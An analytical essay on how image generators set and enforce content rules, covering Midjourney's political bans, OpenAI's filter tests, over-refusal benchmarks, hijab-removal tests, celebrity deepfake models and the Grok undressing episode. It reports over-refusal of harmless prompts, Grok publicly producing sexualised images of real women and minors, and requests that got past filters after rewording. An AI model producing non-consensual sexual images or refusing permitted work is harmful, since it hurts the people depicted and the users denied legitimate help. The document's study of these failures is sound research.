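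Midjourney's appeal to "the broadest number of users" fits poorly with applying its rules to private pictures, and bans may not please the largest number of people. Suppose there are ten controversial subjects, each of which upsets 5 per cent of users and appeals to another 20 per cent. If people's tastes in one subject are unrelated to their tastes in the others, banning all ten would deprive 89 per cent of users of something they wanted to make. A company might still choose the bans to protect its revenue, if upset users leave and disappointed ones stay, but that is a different reason from pleasing the most users. Midjourney says its decision-making is "not a democracy" and offers no figures on what its users want.

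Midjourney's founder, David Holz, was more candid about why the company blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2022. "We just want to minimize drama," he wrote in the company's chat, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). He thought political satire would eventually endanger people in China "from using the service", which could mean that they would be punished or lose access. The Independent's *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* quoted him as adding that the ability of people in China to use the technology mattered more than other people's ability to make satire.

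Set out as an argument, this becomes:

1. If Midjourney permits satire of Xi, people in China may lose the service or suffer for using it.
2. Their access is worth more than other users' satire of Xi.
3. So Midjourney should block pictures of Xi for everyone.

The second premise isn't absurd, since an image generator may matter a great deal to millions of Chinese users, though someone in San Francisco could reject it. A bigger problem is that the conclusion is too broad. It covers respectful portraits as well as satire, and it applies everywhere, although Holz doesn't explain why a block inside China wouldn't be enough. (China might have cut off the whole service even with such a block, which would help his case.) Midjourney also applied the argument inconsistently. It allowed pictures of Vladimir Putin, although Russia has fined people since 2019 for insulting the authorities. Holz spoke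 of the "greater good", but harm to Xi himself plays no part in his reasoning.

Holz was just as direct before the 2024 American election, when Midjourney began to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech." This supports the view that Midjourney bans campaign images to stay out of arguments, since a company mainly worried about deceived voters would have had a more flattering reason to give.

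### Grok and the R-rated film

Elon Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In American cinemas, people under 17 need a parent or adult guardian with them to see an R-rated film. The comparison is a good argument for permitting invented nudes, because adults may already watch such scenes and Musk's wording excludes real people, who in a film would have agreed to appear.

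The comparison with R-rated films, if taken seriously, would also limit what Grok makes. Films with fully explicit sex don't normally get an R rating, but SpaceXSI's usage policy has no rule against pornography of invented adults, and WIRED found fully explicit Grok videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. A film rating also restricts who gets in, so by the same comparison SpaceXSI should check ages at least as well as a cinema does. Musk's other remarks are harder to reconcile with his company's rules. NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) reports that he called attempts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship", but SpaceXSI's policy now forbids undressing real people.

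But in May 2026 SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker, warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes brought "heightened risks", including reputational harm and potential non-consensual imagery, IBTimes UK reported. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so this warning is better evidence of what SpaceX considered likely than Musk's posts about films.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

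Jang says employees shouldn't be the arbiters of what people create, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide what counts as harmful. Critics could fairly say that the new test lets staff make the same judgements as before and give a more respectable reason for them. Boucher (2023), a blogger who used Midjourney for political images, made a similar complaint about a warning that covered "disrespectful, harmful, misleading" portrayals of public figures. He argued that disrespect towards candidates for high office isn't automatically harmful, and that any generated image could mislead. Without "disrespectful" and "misleading", he wrote, the rule only forbids harmful images, which is so broad that it hardly defines anything.

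Boucher is right about disrespect. He overstates the point about misleading images, because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph. A claim of harm can be checked in a way that a claim of bad taste can't, which partly answers his worry about "harm". Whoever claims harm should be able to name a victim and explain how the picture would hurt them. If staff can do neither for the severed limbs, their objection fails by their own standard. This test doesn't settle cases such as religious satire, where people disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI more or less concedes this, writing in its account of the Model Spec that what is "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions. Publishing the Spec at least lets outsiders object to particular decisions.

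Another reply is that no single company's values matter as much any more. In a comment on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the programmer Simon Willison recalled that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it felt as if San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world. He thought the growing number of developers had ended that. He is right about people who want to make something, because they can go elsewhere, but more developers make things worse for anyone who doesn't want a picture of themselves made, since it takes only one permissive developer to allow it.

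### Who has to object?

The opt-out list has drawn a different criticism, that it leaves the work to the person in the picture. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that many pictures of public figures appeared after OpenAI's launch, and that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. Under Jang's wording, anyone the model can depict may opt out, but people can only find out whether it can depict them by trying. One reader of her essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" people, but the list could do little for them because the danger comes from uploaded photos.

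Meta applied an opt-out policy to ordinary people in July 2026. Its Muse Image model let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities objected. Jang defends opt-out on the grounds that a company shouldn't judge who is important, but that doesn't justify Meta's policy, because opt-in would avoid that judgement just as well. Protecting satire is a better reason for opt-out, but it applies to hardly anyone with a public Instagram account.

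### Freedom as a selling point

"Creative freedom" might also be a euphemism for keeping up with competitors. The Decoder raised this possibility about OpenAI's 2025 changes. The Model Spec gives it some support, because OpenAI writes there that it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. OpenAI probably believes the same about itself. Musk, meanwhile, was marketing Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards, as Fortune (2026) noted.

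The timing is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks. Jang's 2024 remarks to NPR about nudity, which Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* also reported, came before Grok could generate images. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI described its February 2025 changes to the Spec as a move away from "AI paternalism". Fortune's expert thought the later announcement of erotica was a signal to users who were demanding it. Demand from users is a commercial reason, but we would also expect it if the old rules blocked things that people had good reason to want.

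The fate of the erotica plan is better evidence. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the plan twice before shelving it, and that staff, investors and advisers all objected. The retreat suggests that we shouldn't rely on Jang's arguments to predict what OpenAI will do when giving users freedom hurts the company. It doesn't refute those arguments, since a company can adopt a sound argument because it is profitable.

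### The price of caution

In *Censoring the technologies of free expression*, written when DALL·E 2 was new, the free-speech group FIRE makes the general case against caution. It says a generated image can involve the speech interests of four parties: the programmers, the user who writes the prompt, anyone who shares the result, and the audience that wants to see it. FIRE also compares image generators with the printing press, which spread falsehoods as its critics feared but brought scientific and cultural advances that no censor could have foreseen. For harmful pictures, it points to existing remedies. For example, if someone posts a generated image of you breaking into their car, you can sue for defamation, just as you could if they had used Photoshop.

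FIRE was arguing against government regulation. The First Amendment doesn't require a private company to generate any image and, if anything, protects its choice to refuse. The point about unforeseen benefits still applies to company rules, most strongly to the broadest ones, such as Midjourney's ban on blood.

The comparison with Photoshop is weaker. FIRE says the only difference is the "level of effort", but much of what limited the number of fakes was the effort of making them. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for someone who can't identify the person who made the picture, can't afford a lawyer, or only learns of it after thousands of people have seen it. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so the subject of an openly labelled fake nude may have no defamation claim.

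## Tests of what the generators refuse and allow

An image generator can fail by producing images its maker forbids or by refusing requests its maker allows. OpenAI publishes figures on forbidden images that get past its filters. Evidence on needless refusals comes mostly from academics and journalists, whose tests are often small and tend to cover versions that are one or two releases out of date.

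### OpenAI's tests of its own filters

For Images 2.0, the April 2026 version, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its policy. An automated grader judged that 685 of them, or 22 per cent, broke it. The check on finished images caught 598 of these and the check on prompts caught another 60, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

Those 27 pictures are 3.9 per cent of the rule-breaking pictures in the test, but only 0.9 per cent of all the pictures. The first figure measures the filters alone, and the second measures the filters and the generator together. In the version's "thinking" mode, in which the software reasons about a request before drawing, the filters missed 12.5 per cent of the rule-breaking pictures, more than three times the share in the ordinary mode. But OpenAI had trained this mode to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7 per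 cent of its pictures broke the rules, and only 0.8 per cent both broke the rules and got past the filters. The remaining bad pictures were probably subtler, which would explain why the filters missed a larger share of them.

Images 2.5, from September, comes in two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI reported that 1.09 per cent of its test prompts got an unsafe picture past Sunburst's safeguards and 1.41 per cent past Flare's. It reported 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, nearly double the figure it gave for the same product in April. Presumably the prompts or the grading had changed, so it is safer to compare only figures from the same report. Even within the same report, none of the differences in unsafe pictures between the old and new models was statistically significant.

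The results for Sunburst vary a good deal by subject:

| Subject of the test prompts | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
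| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including religious satire and compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The last column is less informative than it looks because some of the groups are small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If so, the drop from 2.56 per cent for Images 2.0 to zero for Sunburst reflects a single picture. There seem to have been 193 sexual prompts, so the fall from 2.07 to 0.52 per cent would be from four pictures to one.

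In the other two columns, prompts meant to produce gore or hate usually ended in an acceptable picture, but sexual prompts nearly always ended in no picture. OpenAI's generator may be able to tone down gore or hate more easily than sexual content, or the filters may block sexual requests on much weaker grounds. The test can't show which explanation is right, because every prompt in it was an attempt to break the rules, and neither report gives the rate at which the filters block harmless requests.

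For the same reason, we can't work out from the 1.09 per cent figure how many unsafe pictures ChatGPT produces in a week. That depends on how often people ask for them, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose people make 4 billion requests a week and one in 1,000 is as determined an attempt to break the rules as OpenAI's test prompts. The filters would then miss about 44,000 pictures. If only one in 100,000 is, they would miss about 440. OpenAI warns that the figures don't represent ordinary use.

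The test also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a real user can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 per cent chance of success, a user would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe picture after 64 attempts, unless OpenAI suspended the account first. Outside researchers reported in October 2026 that safeguards at both OpenAI and Google could be defeated.

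### Requests to edit a picture

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini, a small OpenAI model called GPT Image 1 Mini, and two versions of Qwen, an image editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories such as violence, hate and politics. They paired each picture with the same nine editing instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three asked the software to hide or soften something sensitive; and three had a harmful purpose. They sent all 5,940 combinations to each model.

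Gemini refused 87.1 per cent of the harmful instructions and the OpenAI model refused 81.6 per cent. Whether the picture was safe made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1 per cent of the harmful instructions when the picture was safe and 12.7 per cent when it was unsafe. With neutral instructions, Gemini refused only 24.2 per cent of the unsafe pictures and the OpenAI model only 22.4 per cent, so both systems were judging mainly by the user's words. The OpenAI model refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation tool had rated the two as equally risky.

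Yang and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to brighten a violent photograph is not obviously right, because the photograph already exists and may be a news picture. Refusing to obscure what is harmful or private in it is much harder to defend. Refusing to blur a real victim's face, for example, protects nobody, including the victim. Yet both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer.

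Words mattered most except when the pictures were sexual. In this category, the OpenAI model allowed 60.4 per cent of the edits to safe pictures but only 14.8 per cent of the edits to unsafe ones. Each category had 30 unsafe pictures and 270 requests to edit them, 180 of which were neutral or protective. The model allowed 40 requests, so it must have refused at least 140 of those 180. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that software for detecting nudity is more mature because companies have used it for over a decade. What a company enforces may therefore depend partly on what its filters can recognise, whatever principle it had in mind.

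They also compared the 11 categories with the companies' written policies. By their reading, OpenAI explicitly prohibits all 11. Google explicitly prohibits nine, covers shocking content by implication and doesn't address political content. Alibaba explicitly prohibits six, covers harassment and shocking content by implication, and leaves out self-harm, public health and politics.

The results for politics were the opposite of what one would expect from these policies. OpenAI's model allowed 190 of the 270 requested edits to the unsafe political pictures (70.4 per cent), while Gemini, whose maker supposedly has no rule on the subject, allowed only 94 (34.8 per cent). Since 180 of the requests were neutral or protective, Gemini must have refused at least 86 of those, and OpenAI's model must have allowed at least ten harmful edits.

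Part of the mismatch arises because the study's categories come from OpenAI's 2022 policy for DALL·E 2, which treated any picture of a politician as suspect. OpenAI's current usage policy restricts campaigning but not pictures of politicians as such, so many of the edits its model allowed may not have broken any rule. Gemini's refusals are harder to explain from Google's policy and look like over-refusal. Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the two in the study, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

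Alibaba's Qwen shows that a written policy does little by itself. When the researchers ran a downloaded copy on their own machines, it allowed all 5,940 edits. Alibaba's hosted version blocked only 7.2 per cent of the harmful instructions, although the company's policy covers most of the categories.

### The hijab and the dress

In September 2026 Julien Odoul, a French MP from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman crossing a street. She was not a public figure. The original showed her in a hijab and a long dress, but in Odoul's version her hair was uncovered and she wore a sleeveless top and trousers. The Guardian then tested whether ordinary chatbots would make this kind of edit, and published the results on 1 October.

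According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan tested the generators with an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab when asked. Gemini at first refused, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that it cited the need for the person's consent. When Bhuiyan asked for the woman to look more "western", Gemini showed her with her hair uncovered. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit too, but removed the turban only after Bhuiyan reworded the request.

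ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT said this would expose her body, whereas taking off a hijab only changed a head covering. Grok offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear or a different outfit. OpenAI, Google and Grok's maker declined to comment.

Consent can't explain ChatGPT's two answers, because a consent rule would forbid both edits or neither. If the software treated the woman as real, OpenAI's service terms required her consent for both, since each would reproduce her likeness from an uploaded picture. If it treated her as invented, neither edit needed consent, and OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on nude adults. A rule about exposed skin fits both answers. Grok's offer of underwear suggests that its limit was closer to nudity than to exposed skin in general.

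Grok's usage policy forbids "undressing" real people, so the outcome there depends partly on whether a headscarf counts as clothing under that rule. Someone could argue that it shouldn't, because people often ask for changes to hats and hairstyles, and a filter that demanded proof of consent for each would be too burdensome. An uncovered head is also not sexual to most viewers.

But the viewers' reaction is the wrong test if the aim is to protect the person in the picture. A woman who covers her hair in front of strangers has decided what they may see of her, much as other women do with their clothes. A picture with invented hair can still harm her, just as a fake nude harms its victim even though the body isn't hers. The harm may well be smaller in most cases, but it is the same kind. A company could block the removal of a hijab from an uploaded photograph without also blocking the removal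 of a baseball cap. Gemini's initial refusal suggests that software can already make this distinction. Its later compliance fits Yang and colleagues' finding that these systems respond mostly to how the user phrases an instruction.

The Guardian's test was small, and chatbots can answer the same request differently on different days. Their explanations are weaker evidence than their edits, since a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. ChatGPT removed the hijab, then wrote later in the same exchange that exposing a Muslim woman's hair could violate her privacy, so it apparently had the relevant information when it made the edit.

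Reuters tested more plainly sexual requests, but did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts. In its second round, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests, typically with a warning about consent. ChatGPT gave these warnings when requests were sexual, but concerns about consent did not stop it from removing a hijab.

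Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes its author's test of 25 paid services that generate images or professional headshots. When the author uploaded photographs of women in hijabs, 22 of the services replaced the hijab with generated hair. The article describes this as a design flaw. Rules against malicious requests would not prevent it, because the services can remove a hijab without being asked to.

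### Harmless requests that the filters block

Academics were measuring over-refusal well before the current generators appeared. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) wrote 161 prompts about people who face social stigma, for example because of an illness or an occupation. They tried each prompt on three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator. Of the 805 attempts, 24.17 per cent triggered some form of moderation.

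All the models except Midjourney blocked a portrait of a pole dancer, but every one of them drew a mafia boss, an assassin and a smuggler. Pole dancing is legal and murder isn't, so neither lawbreaking nor harm can explain the difference. Four of the five blocked a breastfeeding baby. These results fit the offence principle, or a company's worry about anything that might turn out sexual. (The mafia boss was only a portrait, of course, and nobody had asked to see him at work.)

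The generators blocked every prompt containing the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Yet when Riccio and colleagues left out the word and asked for new versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* or Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, the Stability AI models produced nude figures, and Midjourney did the same for Michelangelo's *David*. Midjourney had one of the strictest written rules on nudity but blocked the fewest prompts overall. Evidently its filter was there to catch the word, while the company could use the rule to remove whatever it found later.

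Only DALL·E 3 interfered with political portraits. It blocked requests for a Nazi official, a fascist president and a Red Army official, returned a black screen for an environmentalist president, and drew a communist dictator. This pattern seems unlikely to be intentional. The researchers tried each prompt only once per model, so some of these results may be due to chance.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test. They used an AI model to write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. They also made a harmful counterpart for nearly every harmless prompt in the set they tested. A perfect generator would refuse all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

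| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 for software developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

DALL·E 3 appears twice because OpenAI offered the same generator to the public through ChatGPT and to developers building their own products. The public version refused 33 more of every 100 harmless prompts than the developer version, but only 19 more of every 100 harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter rules for a broader public. If so, this is good evidence for the audience principle, since the generator was the same and its users differed. ChatGPT, which sits between the user and the generator, could also account for some of the extra refusals.

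Concern for the person depicted explains the public version's refusals less well. It rejected 88 per cent of the harmless prompts about individuals' private information, a category whose source material included James Bond's driving licence. It also refused more of the harmless prompts about crime than of the harmful ones, which would be unlikely if the filter were based on the harm a picture might do. For example, it refused to design a video game scene about planning heroin routes but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers doing so.

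The rates in this test are far higher than an ordinary user would have seen. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another AI model often refused, and they decided for themselves what counted as harmless. They assumed, for instance, that educational use of copyrighted material was fair, though a company might reasonably disagree. Yang and colleagues later measured the effect of choosing awkward material. Gemini blocked 14 per cent of the benign edits in their main test but 3.6 per cent when the pictures were ordinary photographs. For OpenAI's model, the rate fell from 11.5 to 0.7 per cent.

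Newer measurements suggest that the problem now differs sharply between companies. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, including 44 per cent of those about race and 29.9 per cent of those about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3 per cent. Some of the prompts that Google's model refused every time were neutral, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. That prompt is vague, which might explain why it produced no image, but OpenAI's model returned images for nearly all the prompts.

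Google's written rules forbid hatred but not pictures of Persians, so at least the neutral cases are over-refusals. The company had to pause Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after an embarrassment over race, and it may have become cautious about the subject. The refusals may therefore be meant to protect the brand, though the study doesn't test the cause.

OpenAI's newer models still refuse some requests by mistake. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the tools tested, some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, and others when they stated that the content was fictional. A user who gives up after one attempt may therefore think the rules are stricter than they are.

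### Characters, celebrities and forged documents

Of the test requests, Darth Vader at a birthday party was the only one that a company would be expected to refuse solely because of legal risk. The best evidence on requests like it comes from Sony AI, a research division of a company that owns many film and game characters and so has an interest in the answer. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of 14 models, using 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it.

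OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 16 per cent of the prompts and Google's Nano Banana 11 per cent. Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1 per cent, and the three open-weight models, which the researchers ran themselves, refused none. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity. Blocking names is therefore feasible, and OpenAI and Google chose to do much less of it.

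The refusals suggest that OpenAI and Google were worried about different things. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 37 per cent of prompts that described a superhero or villain in about 60 words without a name, and 7 per cent of similar descriptions of celebrities. Google's Nano Banana refused 12 per cent of the superhero and villain prompts and 34 per cent of the celebrity prompts. OpenAI's pattern is what we would expect from a company that allows pictures of public figures but fears lawsuits from film studios. Google's pattern fits concern for real people better, although Google may also have feared lawsuits from celebrities.

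On average, the generators refused logos less often than any other category, even though logo owners are well equipped to sue. This is only weak evidence against legal risk as an explanation for refusals, because a logo in a private picture seldom infringes a trademark.

A filter on names also misses many prompts that produce recognisable subjects. Averaged over all 14 models, 27 to 28 per cent of prompts that didn't name a subject still produced a recognisable version of it, compared with about half of those that did. Hoag and colleagues used an AI model to recognise the subjects, and it was right only about two-thirds of the time on a separate set of pictures. The refusal rates are more reliable because they come from the companies' own error codes, but those codes don't distinguish copyright refusals from other kinds.

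Fake documents are a better test of how much a generator helps people do real-world harm, since a forged identity card is useful only if it fools someone. In Abrar's *We Tested Four AI Models on Fake IDs*, Gemini produced a realistic national identity card for a fictional person after several instructions. Grok neither warned nor refused, but its cards were flawed, with a stretched photograph. A convincing identity card could do more damage than most of the pictures blocked in the academic tests.

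OpenAI did test directly for uplift in one field. Before releasing Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to examine diagrams the generator had made in response to dangerous requests. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a novice, and OpenAI added a special filter for biology. This followed the uplift principle, since the company based the restriction on how much the tool adds to a wrongdoer's abilities.

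### Bans with no filter behind them

Stable Diffusion's refusal rates are low because of how people use it. Even with an optional checker for unsafe images, it refused only 16.5 per cent of the harmful sexual prompts in Cheng and colleagues' tests, while the other systems refused at least 98 per cent. Anyone who runs the model at home can leave the checker out.

Users can also train the model to draw one particular person by making a small add-on file from a modest number of photographs, which they can then share online. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these files on Civitai, a model-sharing site. By December 2024 it hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Some of the subjects were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers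 examined more closely on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women.

Hugging Face's written rules banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai's banned showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" but did not clearly ban models that could produce such pictures. An uploader on Civitai could therefore comply by posting a model with innocent sample images, even if people who downloaded it could use it to make the banned pictures.

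Among the Stable Diffusion models that Hawkins and colleagues checked, 11 per cent of those on Civitai depicted real people, against 0.3 per cent on Hugging Face. For Flux, a newer family of open-weight models, the shares were 35 and 14.5 per cent. Hugging Face's clearer ban may have discouraged some uploaders, though the sites also attract different users. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 such models. None of the descriptions that the researchers examined, on either site, mentioned the subject's consent.

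For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they had to infer what people wanted the models for. About 15 per cent of the celebrity models on Civitai carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer had tags such as "nude". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels, so the tags probably understate sexual use. Download counts don't measure how many pictures people made, because a single file can produce any number.

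Civitai did enforce its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, and the study found no models designed to make them. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models meant for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. It could have searched for models of real adults in much the same way, since most had the person's name in the title. One user had uploaded 975 of them. In May 2025, after the period the study covers, Civitai banned all models of real people.

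## The Grok undressing episode and the laws on intimate images

By the end of December 2025, users of the social network X could get a sexual picture of a woman by replying to her photo and tagging Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI (now SpaceXSI). Grok posted the picture in the thread, where she and everyone else could see it. To make a sexual picture of a real person with a model from Civitai, someone had to find the right file, download it and run it.

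xAI says it became aware of these pictures on 28 December, and X announced a block on such edits on 14 January. Each picture wronged its subject as much on the first date as on the second, but in between, the number of pictures grew and pressure from governments, journalists and victims increased. The timing and form of the company's response are therefore evidence of which principle it was following.

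### From "spicy" mode to the edit button

Little of the technology was new that December. X users had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit pictures since about April 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July xAI released Grok Imagine, a model better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. Grok's "spicy" mode, which removed protections on adult content, was introduced the same month, according to Duong's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (2026).

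On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. Musk promoted the feature with a picture of himself in a bikini, as Belanger reported in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (2026). The button sent users to Grok's website, where the results stayed private unless the user shared them. Most of the trouble came instead from the @Grok account, which replied in public. A single attempt was probably about as likely to succeed as it had been in the summer, but far more people now knew they could try.

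X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began a crisis procedure on 28 December. On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently breaking xAI's policy. X's safety team responded the next day by blaming the users who had prompted Grok, without apologising for how Grok worked (Belanger, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026).

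On 9 January Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, a change the Canadian report dates to 8 January. This did little to protect the people pictured, because subscribers could still use Grok to undress them. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". It did reduce the number of people who could make such images. It is also consistent with a concern about legal exposure, because the police can more easily trace a user whose card details are on file. But the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder, quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), pointed out that users can give false details and use temporary payment methods.

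By then the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X.

X announced two more restrictions on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any location. Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

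### Three million pictures in eleven days

The best-known estimate of the scale is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted a picture as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed someone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids.

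An AI tool put 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures, or 65 per cent, in this category. Software also helped to find sexualised pictures of children, and reviewers then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18, which left 101. CCDH scaled both counts up to the full set, which its results imply was about 4.62 million:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

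CCDH's total of 3,002,712 pictures over eleven days averages about 190 a minute. The estimate for children works out to one picture every 41 seconds.

Sampling error matters very little for the larger figure. With a sample of 20,000 pictures, the 95 per cent margin is only about 30,000 either way. Sampling error matters more for the estimate for children, which is based on a count of only 101 and has a 95 per cent range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

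Errors by the AI tool could shift the estimate more than chance does. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for the tool. This measure combines the share of flagged pictures that are sexualised with the share of sexualised pictures that the tool finds. Readers can't tell from the score whether the tool more often flags pictures wrongly or misses sexualised ones. If 91 per cent of the flagged pictures were sexualised and the tool found 99 per cent of all sexualised pictures, the true total would be about 2.8 million. If the two rates were swapped, it would be about 3.3 million.

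It is harder to know what the 3 million pictures were, because CCDH didn't have the prompts or the original photographs. It couldn't tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. A photorealistic picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts, and so does a user's edit of her own beach photo. One victim could also appear in hundreds of pictures. A count of pictures therefore can't support Belanger's statement that "perhaps millions were harmed". But the estimate also omits cartoons, pictures from before 29 December, and anything users made on Grok's own site or app and didn't post on X.

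Other counts are also very large. The Canadian report cites a press estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December. A New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes an analysis of 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. The analysis used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify whether they were sexual. Nolan reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed the @Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

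### What the company already knew

Before the outcry, xAI had noted in its own privacy assessment of Grok that the software could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of people might make them. It also did not assess the @Grok account separately, because it considered the account just another way to use existing features.

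The last of these decisions looks like the worst. A bikini edit is harmful even when only one user sees it in a private chat, but @Grok published the same edit under the victim's own post. xAI may have misjudged the scale, but it must have known that such pictures were harmful.

The company could also act quickly. It told the commissioner that on 8 January it had stopped @Grok from answering prompts for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that over half the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10 per cent. Most of that fall must have happened before X announced its wider block, though we can't tell from the figures how much was due to the new filter and how much to the restriction to paying users. The commissioner thought that taking more than ten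 days to introduce such measures was too long.

### A block that stops at the border

X's two restrictions of 14 January followed different principles. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the ban on editing applied in every jurisdiction, while the ban on generating pictures depended on local law. X said the generation ban applied "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

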